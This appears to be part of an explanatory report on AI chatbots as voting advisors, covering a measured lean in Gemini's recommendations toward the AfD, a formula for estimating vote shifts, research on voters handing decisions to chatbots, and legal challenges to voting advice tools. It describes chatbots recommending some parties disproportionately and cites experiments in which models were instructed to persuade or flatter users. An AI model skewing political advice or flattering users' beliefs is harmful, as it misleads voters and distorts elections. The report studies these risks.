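- The AfD won 20.8% in the election itself, which reduces the gap to about 8 points, although the whole electorate and the survey respondents are not the same people.
- The expert model, which is the fairest comparison because it uses the same voters and the same three issues, puts the gap at 9 or 10 points.

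Vote shares are a weak benchmark, since people also vote on leaders, records and tactics, which Gemini had no information about. The expert model avoids that problem, but its results depend on how it scores disagreement and importance. It adds up disagreements without squaring them first. It also multiplies each one by the issue's importance rating, so an issue rated 5 counts five times as much as one rated 1, and an issue that a voter called "not important at all" still counts.

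A more basic choice is whether the closest party is the right one. Some political scientists think voters prefer a party that takes their side strongly to one that shares their exact position. One version of this idea measures how far voter and party are from the middle of the scale and multiplies the two numbers. On a scale from 1 to 11, where the middle is 6, take a voter at 8 on immigration, a moderate party at 8 and a radical one at 11:

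- Closeness puts the moderate party first, with a distance of 0 against 3.
- Taking sides puts the radical party first, with a score of (8 − 6) × (11 − 6) = 10 against (8 − 6) × (8 − 6) = 4.

Some of Gemini's extra AfD recommendations would be correct under the second rule, which Atkinson and Saproza mention as a possible explanation. But the rule should also favour radical parties on the left, and Gemini recommended Die Linke less often than the expert model did, so the rule can't explain the whole pattern.

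The disagreement over rules also affects how to interpret the 70% match between Gemini and the expert model. Louwerse and Rosema found that most StemWijzer users would have received different advice under another spatial model, so two reasonable formulas might match no more often than that. The Dutch test has the same problem, because its two benchmarks, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, can give the same voter different advice.

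Researchers could deal with this by running several defensible formulas on the same voters. If, for example, the formulas recommended the AfD to between 17% and 24% of them, an advisor that recommended it to 22% would be within the range of reasonable disagreement, but a figure of 29% would need an explanation. Researchers could also check whether the advisor ranks a party first when it agrees with the voter on everything. Most formulas do this, but the rule about taking sides can rank a more radical party higher. An advisor that did the same should at least explain why to the voter.

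Velez proposes the more practical standard of asking what the voter would do otherwise. Few people will spend hours researching candidates at a county office. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He would still prefer them to draw on a checked database of candidates' positions.

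By that standard Gemini did well, since about four respondents would have gained congruence for every one who lost it. But the same answers gave the AfD one and a half times as many recommendations as the expert model did. A voter deciding whether to consult Gemini would reasonably care about the gain in congruence, while a rival party would care about the extra AfD recommendations.

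## How far AI advisors could shift an election result

At present, an AI advisor that leans towards one party would probably change that party's vote share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If almost everyone who uses chatbots asked one how to vote, and a fifth of them did what it suggested, the change could reach several points. Nobody has measured such a shift in a real election, so both figures come from multiplying four quantities:

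- **a** is the share of voters who ask an AI advisor for advice.
- **u** is the share of those people who are open to it, for example because they have not settled on a party.
- **f** is the added chance that an open voter votes for the recommended party because of the advice.
- **b** is a party's excess share of recommendations, compared with what a stated benchmark would give it for the same voters.

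gross shift = a × u × f

net shift to one party = a × u × f × b

If 21% of a million voters ask an AI advisor, that is 210,000 people. A quarter of them, 52,500, are open to advice, and 6.7% of those, about 3,500, vote for the recommended party when they otherwise would not have. The gross shift is 0.35 percentage points.

Suppose fair advice would name party A 20% of the time, but this advisor names it 30% of the time. Party A then gets about 1,050 of the changed votes instead of 700, a net shift of 350 votes, or 0.035 percentage points.

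This is the effect of the lean alone. Fair advice can also change the vote totals, for instance if a party's policies are more popular than the party itself. To estimate the whole effect of AI advice, we need to compare the result with how the same people would have voted without it. For Gemini and the AfD, this comparison raises b from about 0.10 to 0.14, and the net shift from 0.035 to 0.05 points.

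The table gives a low and a high case. "Measured" means researchers measured the quantity for AI advice itself, "borrowed" means they measured something similar, and "assumed" means no direct evidence supports the number.

| Input | Low case | Basis | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, voters who ask | 0.21 | Measured, but with a broader question | 0.6 | Borrowed from general chatbot use |
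| u, users open to advice | 0.25 | Borrowed from VAA users | 1 | Assumed |
| f, added chance of following | 0.067 | Borrowed from undecided voters in the UK VAA experiment | 0.2 | Assumed |
| b, excess recommendations | 0.10 | Measured for Gemini and the AfD | 0.3 | Assumed, with some support from the Dutch chatbot test |
| **Gross shift** | **0.35 points** | | **12 points** | |
| **Net shift** | **0.035 points** | | **3.6 points** | |

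The net shift in the high case is about 100 times that in the low case, although no input differs by more than a factor of four. Raising one input in the low case to its high value gives a net shift of only 0.10 to 0.14 points, so a large shift requires several inputs to be high at once.

### How many voters ask

The low value of a comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. In it, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Many of them may only have wanted to know what a ballot measure would do. The figure for using AI to decide whom to vote for was 10%.

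Other surveys found similar levels of interest. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that in May, 15% of US registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% who expected to rely on news articles and 62% on friends, family and colleagues. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) reported that 10% of more than 1,000 people said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, while 13% were unsure and 77% thought it unlikely. The researchers extrapolated the 10% to about 1.8 million people, which assumes that everyone who said they were likely to ask will do so.

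Actual use may fall well short of what people tell pollsters. In Anthropic's data from a single week in September, one US conversation in 10,000 included a request for voting advice. If a typical user had 20 conversations that week, about one user in 500 would have asked. At that rate, it would take 50 weeks for one user in ten to ask once. This doesn't disprove the surveys, because requests probably rise sharply just before an election and people who use Claude for work may have far more than 20 conversations a week. But it suggests that 21% is a generous figure for a low case.

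The high value, 0.6, assumes that everyone who uses a chatbot also asks it how to vote. In September 2025, 59% of US adults had asked a chatbot something in the past month, according to Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) has a similar result for that November, when 38% never used AI in their everyday lives. That share was 51% in April, so the proportion who use AI could still rise above 0.6.

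Political use is less common. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of US adults said in March 2026 that they never used chatbots to learn about politics. The other 44% or so do at least sometimes, including to check claims they have seen online.

Refusals lower the effective value of a, because a voter who gets no recommendation can't follow one. The reduction may be small, since Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried were usually willing to name a party when pressed.

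### How many are open to advice

Nobody has measured u for AI advisors, but two VAA studies suggest a value of about a quarter. In Denmark, 25% of participants said their main reason for using the tool was to find out whom to vote for. In the UK study, the gain was 6.7 points among undecided voters and 1.6 points overall. If the overall gain came entirely from undecided voters, they made up about 24% of the sample (1.6 ÷ 6.7).

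This is also a check on the low case, in which the gain among all users is 0.25 × 0.067, or 1.7 points. The estimate depends less on the exact definition of an "open" voter than it seems to, because a broader definition would raise u but lower the average effect on those voters.

Other evidence points to somewhat higher values:

- If everyone in the AP-NORC poll who would use AI to decide on a candidate was also among those who would use it to learn about one, u would be 10 ÷ 21, or 0.48.
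- Verasight found that 37% of US adults were very or somewhat comfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.
- In the 2025 Dutch election, 40% of voters made their final choice on election day or in the few days before it, according to Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek's *Kernbevindingen rapport 'Veelstemmig'* (2026).

None of these is exactly the same as being open to an AI's recommendation. A Dutch voter who hesitates between two parties until the last evening may ignore any advice that names a third. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), only 8% of US adults supported AI recommending how people should vote, while 73% opposed it. The split was almost the same for AI giving instructions for making weapons, at 7% to 76%. But people may accept help for themselves that they dislike in general.

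Using 0.48 for u in the low case would nearly double the net shift, to 0.068 points. The high case sets u at 1, which amounts to assuming that a lifelong party member who asks about pensions is as open to advice as an undecided voter.

The high value of f is also hard to justify from existing evidence. The closest support comes from Jakob Linaa Jensen's *The effects of VAAs in Danish elections 2007-22*, which reports that more than one in five people in a 2022 survey said VAAs had changed their choice of party or candidate. The abstract lists only 151 respondents for that year, compared with 970 to 3,589 for the four earlier elections. The figure also relies on people's own accounts of why they changed. For comparison, chatbots instructed to campaign for a candidate each changed intended votes by at most about 7 points.

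The high value of 0.3 for b is extreme but has some empirical basis. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that one chatbot put one of the same two parties first in more than 80% of cases. If the chatbot divided those recommendations equally between the two, each party came first in about 40% of cases, which is about 32 percentage points more than it would get from an even split among a dozen parties.

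### What a one-point shift would take

The formula can also be turned round to show how many users would have to follow the advice to move one party by a given amount. For a net shift of one percentage point, the share of users whose votes the advice changes must be:

u × f = 0.01 ÷ (a × b)

If 60% of voters ask and b is 0.10, this comes to 0.167, or one user in six. These must be users who would otherwise have voted differently, so those whose own party ranked first don't count.

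| Voters who ask | Needed if b is 0.10 | Needed if b is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All users | 33% of users |
| 21% | 48% | 16% |
| 60% | 17% | 6% |

In the UK experiment, the share was about 1.6%, and the upper end of its margin of error, 3.7%, is still below every figure in the table. An AI advisor would need to be about ten times as influential as that VAA to move a party's result by one point when 60% of voters ask and b is 0.10.

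An AI advisor could be more influential, since it can answer questions and argue. But the table assumes that people follow a slanted recommendation as readily as an accurate one. If voters followed slanted recommendations half as often as accurate ones, the net shift would be half as large.

The formula leaves out two other ways an advisor could affect the result. The advisor could make some people more or less likely to vote, and it could change what voters think of a party without recommending one. The second effect applies particularly to the 21% in the AP-NORC poll, many of whom wanted information rather than a recommendation.

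### What happened when smartvote spread across Switzerland

The best check against real election results comes from smartvote, a Swiss VAA that ranks individual candidates. It became available in different cantons at different times, so Benesch and colleagues could compare how results changed in cantons with and without it. They used official data from 135 cantonal elections between 1995 and 2018. Where smartvote was available, the number of recommendations it gave averaged 16% to 18% of the number of voters. The share of people who used it was slightly lower, since some used it more than once.

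They found no statistically significant effect on any party's share of the vote:

| Party | Estimated effect on vote share (points) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP) | −0.1 | −1.9 to 1.7 |
| Christian Democrats (CVP) | +0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | +0.1 | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) | −1.3 | −3.6 to 1.0 |
| All other parties | +1.1 | −1.9 to 4.1 |

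The intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors, are too wide to show that party shares stayed the same. With 17% of voters using the tool, the other low-case inputs give a net shift of 0.03 points, which is too small for this study to detect. The high-case inputs give 1.0 point, and a gain of that size is within the interval for every party. The Swiss results are therefore compatible with both cases, and are evidence only against effects much larger than either case predicts at that level of use.

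There is some evidence, though not strong, that voters changed how they filled in their ballots. In these elections they have as many votes as there are seats, and they can replace candidates on a party's list with candidates from other parties. Votes for these other parties' candidates rose by about 2.5 percentage points as a share of all candidate votes (p = 0.086). That is much closer to the gross shift of 3.4 points from the high-case inputs than to the 0.3 points from the low case. But giving one vote out of many to another party's candidate is a smaller step than abandoning a party, so f may be higher in Switzerland than in places where people have a single vote.

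Gains and losses seem to have cancelled out. The Free Democrats, for example, gained votes on other parties' ballots but lost votes from their own unmodified ones, and their total hardly changed. The VAA that Frese and colleagues tested in the 2024 European elections also did not increase support for any political camp.

These tools apply the same scoring rule to every candidate or party, so their b should be small. Their history is reassuring about advice that favors different candidates or parties for different voters, but an advisor that strongly favored one side would be a new case.

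### Did voting advice help the AfD?

Jensen's abstract cites one apparent exception, a study of Germany's 2017 federal election. According to the abstract, the study found that VAA use "significantly explains" the success of the AfD, which nearly tripled its vote. If that is right, it would be evidence of a large net shift to one party.

Wurthmann, Marschall and colleagues, in *Many losers*, used data from a VAA called ParteieNavi to find out what kinds of people intended to vote for the AfD. The data suited this purpose because users had answered 25 policy questions and reported both their 2013 vote and their current intention. The study did not test whether the tool influenced how people voted. It had no comparison group of non-users, and it did not examine which party the tool had recommended to each person.

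In the answers, opposition to immigration was the strongest predictor of support for the AfD rather than the CDU/CSU, followed by negative attitudes to the European Union. In the weighted sample, 27.5% of people who had voted for the CDU/CSU in 2013 intended to vote for the AfD. These people may well have decided to switch before they opened the website.

ParteieNavi was also far too small to have produced the result. It had 12,581 users, while the AfD gained 3.8 million votes between the two elections. If every user had switched to the AfD because of the tool, they would have accounted for 0.3% of the increase. Wahl-O-Mat had many more users, but *Many losers* contains no evidence about its effect on the AfD's vote.

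### When a small shift is enough

A net shift of 0.035 points, the low case, would go unnoticed in most elections. Each of the 150 seats in the Dutch parliament corresponds to about 0.67% of the vote, so the low case equals about a twentieth of a seat and the high case equals more than five seats.

Some elections are much closer than that. In February 2025, BSW won 4.98% of the German vote and missed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by about 9,500 votes. Had it entered, the CDU/CSU and SPD coalition would have had no majority. In an electorate the size of Germany's, the low case implies about 175,000 changed votes. If an advisor had recommended BSW 5.5 percentage points less often than the benchmark, the party would have lost about as many votes as it was short.

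Chatbots probably did not keep BSW out of parliament. Fewer people used them at the time, and Atkinson and Saproza tested a later model. But Gemini hardly ever recommended BSW in their test, and when a party is close to the electoral threshold, a small error of this kind can decide whether it wins seats.

The Dutch election that October was also close. The liberal party D66 finished less than 0.3 points ahead of Geert Wilders's PVV, and voters who decided late helped put it there, according to Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek. The chatbots in the Dutch regulator's test had given the PVV about 30% of their recommendations, or 22 points more than an even split among a dozen parties. Suppose 10% of voters asked a chatbot, as the survey by de León and colleagues suggests, and responded as the participants in the UK experiment did:

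0.10 × 0.017 × 0.22 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 points

That would be about 4,000 extra votes for the PVV, compared with a gap of nearly 30,000. The chatbots' lean was therefore probably too small to decide which party came first, but it could have been enough if three times as many voters had asked the chatbots and the advice had been three times as effective.

In a contest between two candidates, each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so the lead would change by 0.07 points in the low case and 7.2 points in the high case. If the winner's lead is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, and the advisor favours the trailing candidate half the time, its lean would change the winner in about 0.35% of contests in the low case and 36% in the high case. Real leads are not spread this evenly, but the difference between the two cases shows that the estimate depends heavily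 on its inputs.

AI advisors may be able to shift local results more than national ones. Several American voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races further down the ballot, which get less news coverage (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms*, 2026). Voters and chatbots both probably have less information about these candidates, so u, f and b could all be higher than in a presidential election.

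### One advisor or several

When voters use different advisors, b is the average of the advisors' leans, weighted by each one's number of users. Suppose one advisor recommends party A 10 points too often, another 10 points too rarely, and a third is neutral. If they have equal numbers of users, b is zero. If 80% of users choose the first and 10% choose each of the others, b is 0.07 (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.10), which is most of the first advisor's lean of 0.10.

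Having several companies in the market limits the shift in an election result only if their products favour different parties. The Dutch and Danish tests suggest that they may not, since models from several developers favoured the same few parties. Similar training text could produce similar mistakes, so a voter who checks one chatbot against another may get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

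A dominant provider adds another risk, because one update can change the advice most users receive. A value of b measured in September could be wrong by election day. StemWijzer's makers, by contrast, settle the statements, party positions and scoring before they open the site.

### Advice more than once

The value of 0.067 comes from a single session with a VAA, while someone may consult a chatbot many times during a campaign. If every consultation gave the same advice and had the same chance of winning over an open voter who had not yet followed it, the combined effect after n consultations would be:

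1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ

After three consultations, this is 0.19, close to the high value of f. It would take 16 consultations to change the votes of two thirds of open users. If a quarter of users are open, that is one sixth of all users.

This estimate is almost certainly too high. People who ignored the first recommendation are probably harder to persuade than those who followed it, and repeating the same reasons gives them nothing new to consider. The effects of VAA advice also faded within days, so later sessions might mainly restore an effect that had worn off. No experiment has compared one AI consultation with several before a real vote.

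### Parties that adapt to the advisor

Parties have an incentive to change how they appear to an advisor once enough voters use it. For example, candidates can misreport their positions to a voting advice application (VAA). *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reviews work on this problem, including research with smartvote data.

A party that misreports its position can produce a lean even when the matching is flawless. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, and three parties stand at 3, 5 and 9. The party at 9 is closest to everyone above 7, so it comes first for 30% of voters. If it reports its position as 7 without changing any of its policies, it is closest to everyone above 6 and comes first for 40%. The party gains an extra 10% of all recommendations, as much as the lean in the low case.

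Makers of voting advice applications (VAAs) compare a party's answers with its platform, which limits how far the party can misrepresent its policies. Chatbots have no such check, so the material that campaigns already write for them could make a party's policies sound more moderate than they are. If every party does this equally well, much of the effect will cancel out, but a small local party may not have the staff to try.

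AI advisors can also make errors when a party honestly changes its position. Atkinson and Saproza point out that a model's training data ends at a certain date, so its answers are unlikely to reflect promises made during the campaign unless it searches for them. A party could keep losing recommendations over an unpopular tax plan it dropped three weeks before the vote, while a rival could keep gaining them from a popular promise it has quietly abandoned.

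## Does taking advice lead voters to hand over the decision?

Researchers do not yet know whether voters who take automated advice come to depend on it, because most studies cover a single session or campaign. Dependence could lead to delegation, where a voter lets a system make the political choice rather than just advise on it. The closest evidence is from tests of what people learn from political tools and records of what they ask chatbots to do, and it shows little sign of delegation in politics. But some people hand personal decisions to chatbots, and they tend to rate those conversations highly.

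### More use does not prove more dependence

VAAs have the longest track record, and in some countries the number of sessions comes close to the size of the electorate, though many sessions are probably repeat visits. *Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge* (Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that people used Belgium's most popular VAA more than seven million times before the June 2024 elections, in an electorate of just over eight million.

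Rising use can increase the total influence of advice without making anyone more dependent on it. Suppose a VAA changes the votes of 2% of its users. If its use grows from 20% to 60% of voters, the share of all votes it changes triples from 0.4% to 1.2%, even though each user responds to it as before.

More than 25 years of online VAAs have produced good evidence about adoption but almost none about dependence. To detect dependence, researchers would have to follow the same voters through several elections and see whether they accept more of the advice each time, or choose less well without it. None of the VAA experiments described earlier did this. The overview of VAA research by Garzia and colleagues covers effects on turnout, party choice and knowledge, but not dependence.

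### What people learn from one session

A voter who learns where the parties stand should need less help at the next election. Matthieu and colleagues tested whether VAAs teach party positions to people aged 16 to 30 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They ran the experiment in the days before two VAAs opened to the public, so nobody in the control group could have used either.

Participants had to judge whether each of seven parties supported or opposed six proposals, such as higher taxes on people with large assets. Those who had just completed the standard voting advice application did no better than the control group (odds ratio 0.99). Those who had completed a version designed for young people did slightly better (odds ratio 1.14), with an estimated 30% chance of a correct answer, compared with 28% in the control group. On the three proposals that the youth version had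 covered, their chance was 22%, compared with 19% in the control group.

The youth version asked about subjects such as student jobs, explained current policy, gave arguments for and against, and let people swipe to answer. The researchers can't tell which of these features helped. They also tested people immediately, so even this small gain may not have lasted until election day.

Uneven dropout makes the gain less certain. The analysis includes 86% of the people assigned to the control group but only 64% of those assigned to a VAA, who had to come back for a second survey. If the least interested people dropped out, the VAA groups would look more knowledgeable than they should. However, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in political interest or background.

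Neither tool made young people worse at recognising party positions, so the experiment provides no evidence of lost skills. But someone who remembers almost nothing from a VAA has as much reason to use it next time as they did the first time.

Chatbots seem to teach people about as much as a search engine does. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They asked 1,147 people to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after the research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements.

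Researching a topic made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The gap between their ratings of the two was 0.26 points wider than on topics they had not researched. The difference between chatbot and search users was 0.02 points. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gains in the trial as almost identical. That is true of the averages, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

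In a follow-up with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade users or to flatter their existing beliefs made no measurable difference to what they learned. This result is more reassuring than those of the persuasion experiments described earlier, perhaps because participants were researching specific factual claims. But Luettgau and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones are more persuasive.

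The trial measured what people believed just after using a chatbot. To measure dependence, researchers would need to see how well people manage without one. They could give some people a chatbot for several months, take it away, and ask everyone in the study to research a new issue. People who had relied on the chatbot might find less than the others, or give up sooner.

Voters might also fail to notice any decline. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot-based VAA mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain than people who rarely or never used one. These self-reported ratings don't show whether daily users learned more, perhaps because they were better at asking questions, or just liked the tool more.

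*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examines how political knowledge and confidence change after chatbot conversations. It concludes that the user's engagement and political efficacy (her belief that she can understand and influence politics) matter more than the chatbot's explanations. The Flemish researchers likewise suspect that their youth version worked because it held people's attention. If so, the voters who make the least effort will learn the least from advice and have the most reason to ask for it again.

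### What people ask chatbots to do

Records of real conversations show how people use chatbots when no researcher has set them a task. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics, defined broadly to include courts and government services, came up in 3.9% of them.

Most political messages asked for practical help. About 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for a document to be summarised, translated or otherwise processed. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. Politics was more common in longer conversations. In WildChat, the largest collection, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. This suggests that people often work through a political question instead of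 accepting the first answer.

Elections were the topic of 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, which made up 3.3% of all its conversations. That means about one WildChat conversation in 630 was about elections.

The data cannot show how many of these people wanted a recommendation. Zu had no category for asking whom to vote for, so these requests would probably count as seeking information. The conversations also come from people who agreed to release them, shared them publicly or tested models on a comparison site, and these people may not be typical voters.

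The writing requests matter more than their 13% share suggests, because a letter to a politician is a political act. A voter who asks a chatbot to write one may send an argument she would not have made herself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI model shifted the opinions in the finished text. Voters could therefore let a chatbot decide part of what they tell politicians while still choosing a party themselves.

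### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues also made the most direct attempt to measure whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives. They analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another version of Claude rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table adds an invented election example for each type of disempowerment.

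| What the conversation could distort | Example from an election | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A chatbot confirms a false rumour that a party will abolish pensions | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A voter lets a chatbot decide whether equality matters more to her than growth | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A voter asks what to do in each race on her ballot and does it | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

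Signs that the harm had actually occurred were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. In 0.048%, they seemed to have adopted a false belief. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

The researchers did not report results for elections or voting. The nearest topics are society and culture, where about 5% to 6% of conversations had moderate or severe potential, and legal and government matters, where about 3% did. The rate was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at 8% to 9.5%, and below 1% for software development. The ranges reflect small differences between the paper and Anthropic's summary. Political choices also involve values, so advice about them may carry more risk than help with code, but the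 study can't show how much more.

The ratings could also miss the kind of delegation that matters most in an election. A conversation usually had to contain at least three requests such as "what should I do?" to be rated moderate for actions. If a voter asks once which party to choose and follows the answer, the conversation could easily fall below that level. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone came back before every election.

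Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment leaves out much of what political agency includes. They do not regard deference as disempowering in itself, and they look at what happened to the user, regardless of whether she lost any abilities. By their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS hasn't been disempowered. A voter who can no longer compare parties might seem to be in the same position, as long as her advisor is accurate.

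If voters who rely on an advisor lose the ability to compare parties, that is more serious than sailors with GPS losing the ability to navigate by the stars, even if the advice is usually good. A sailor soon finds out if GPS has taken her to the wrong harbour, but a voter may never find out that another party would have suited her better, because she sees only what the winners do in office. She also needs some of the skill that the advisor was meant to replace in order to check its advice.

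### People like handing over decisions, until they regret it

Anthropic's summary describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. This fits a consensual loss of control better than manipulation by the machine.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave about 80% a thumbs-up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. It fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on value judgements that were not their own, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who believe something false usually don't know it, and a voter who is badly matched with a party may be satisfied with the advice too.

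The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. People may have become more willing to rely on Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings. Because the researchers did not track individual users over time, the rise is only weak evidence that reliance grows with use.

People's stated views about AI and voting suggest the opposite. In the YouGov poll described earlier, a large majority of US adults opposed AI recommending how people should vote, although Verasight found that people were more accepting of using a chatbot themselves to help choose a candidate. Both questions were about advice, so neither shows how many people would let AI choose for them.

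People's behavior also differs from what they say about trust. Luettgau and colleagues note that most people in surveys do not trust AI with tasks such as giving legal advice. But when they surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters just after the 2024 election, 13% had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs in the run-up. Of these, 87% found it accurate, and 40% felt it had affected their voting intentions. Most of those who felt an effect said it had encouraged them to vote, so they may not have changed parties.

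Conversely, people can use a chatbot heavily and still make the decision themselves. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) describes Lisa Veldran, a retired council employee in Wisconsin who had Gemini make a table comparing candidates for governor. She considers chatbots a research tool that should not determine her vote. Counting how often people consult AI about an election would not distinguish her from someone who votes as it recommends.

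Outside politics, people seem to act on what chatbots tell them. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which participants readily followed personal advice from AI, although it did not improve their well-being. Voters may be more resistant, since many formed party loyalties long before they used a chatbot.

### AI delegates that would vote for citizens

Some proposals would make delegation official. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested that every citizen could have a software agent that learns her political views and votes on legislation for her, an idea he called augmented democracy. Instead of casting one vote for a party every few years, people would have a say on hundreds of separate laws that few of them have time to study.

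Such a delegate has a harder task than a VAA, because it has to predict the user's opinion on bills she may never have heard of, while a VAA works from answers she has just given. If the delegate is right 90% of the time and votes on 1,000 bills, it will cast about 100 votes that she would have cast the other way. She could find them all by studying every bill, but using a delegate was meant to spare her that work. If she checked 50 bills at random, she would find about five mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but she would miss the other 95 or so wrong votes.

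Whether these mistakes change the law depends on their direction. Suppose 48% of citizens support a bill and 52% oppose it. If the delegates misread one person in ten on each side, recorded support is 48.4% (0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 52), and the bill still fails. If they misread one opponent in ten but no supporters, recorded support is 53.2% (48 + 0.1 × 52), and the bill passes. The second set of delegates misreads fewer people, so representing individuals more accurately does not guarantee the result the majority wants.

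Delegates could also remove the evidence needed to check them. The only way to find out whether a delegate represents a citizen is to compare its votes with opinions she formed without it. She will have fewer such opinions if she follows politics less closely because the delegate handles it. If the delegate also explains each bill to her, the opinions she does have may partly come from it. The delegate could then appear to match her views more closely over time even as it represents her independent judgement less.

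A delegate that suggests a vote and waits for approval would avoid some of this, but only if people read the suggestion before approving it.

### Signs that voters are losing agency

Researchers would have to look for growing dependence in what voters do. Four changes would be warning signs if they appeared in the same people over several elections:

| Sign | How to measure it | What researchers have measured so far |
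|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | Include some poor recommendations and count how many people reject them | Reactions to unwelcome advice in a single campaign |
| Less comparison of sources | Record which tools and news sources people consult | Snapshots, such as the 70% of Austrian VAA users in 2024 who had used more than one |
| Inability to give reasons for a vote | Ask people to explain their choice without the tool | Knowledge of party positions, usually after one session |
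| Preferences that converge on the advisor's | Compare users of advisors with different political leanings | Changes of opinion after single conversations, some of which partly lasted for months |

Each of these could also have a harmless cause. For example, people may override an advisor less because it has improved. Suppose a voter follows 70% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones at one election. If she follows 90% and 20% at the next, she has become better at using the advisor. If she instead follows 90% and 60%, she has become worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between the two rates has narrowed from 50 points to 30. The overall number of overrides would fall in both cases, so the test has to include some poor advice to tell them apart. Researchers would need to correct that advice before anyone voted.

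Consulting fewer sources may likewise just save time if one source has the same information as the others. It is more worrying if people also stop checking answers they have reason to doubt, for example because the advisor has given contradictory answers.

Reasons are harder to judge, because many people have always struggled to explain their vote, and a chatbot can supply fluent reasons to repeat. A better test is to ask a follow-up question that the advisor did not cover. For example, a voter who chose a party for its housing policy should be able to say roughly what would change her mind. Researchers would also have to ask people who don't use an advisor the same question, or they might blame AI for a difficulty that voters already had.

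Converging preferences are not always a bad sign. Garzia and colleagues summarise a Swiss study that found partial evidence linking the use of voting advice applications to lower political polarisation. People's views may also converge because they have learned the same facts. Researchers could separate learning from imitation by randomly assigning people to advisors that are equally accurate but lean in different directions. If both groups move towards the same view, shared information is a likely explanation. If each group moves towards its own advisor's leaning, and the gap between the groups widens from year to year, the advisors are shaping their users' preferences.

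## What rules could keep AI advice open to challenge

A party or voter who objects to a VAA's advice can contest it in several ways, most of which do not work against an AI advisor.

### How people can challenge a VAA

Anyone can repeat StemWijzer's or Wahl-O-Mat's calculation from the published rules, and before launch parties can object if their positions have been misread. Public sponsorship is another check, because a state body has to treat parties equally.

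Volt Deutschland, a small party, relied on that duty in 2019 when it challenged Wahl-O-Mat in Cologne's administrative court for letting users compare their answers with at most eight parties at a time. Six days before Germany voted in the European election, the court ordered bpb to take the tool offline until it fixed this. The court found that the limit put smaller and lesser-known parties at a disadvantage and violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities, according to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019). It did not find credible the agency's claim that it could not technically include many more parties.

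Wahl-O-Mat included all the parties, and users chose which eight to compare. But a voter who has never heard of a party is unlikely to pick it, so the limit could still hurt small parties. The Düsseldorf research team that helps develop the tool regretted the shutdown, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*.

The two sides soon settled. In its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), bpb put the cost of the proceedings up to the settlement at about €4,800 and confirmed that it had committed to changing the tool. It also explained that by "technical" it had meant the educational design, not the software.

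Volt could win its case quickly and cheaply because the eight-party limit was visible and applied to every user. A party that a chatbot ignores has no such visible rule to challenge. It would also need a legal claim against a private company, which generally has no constitutional duty to treat parties equally.

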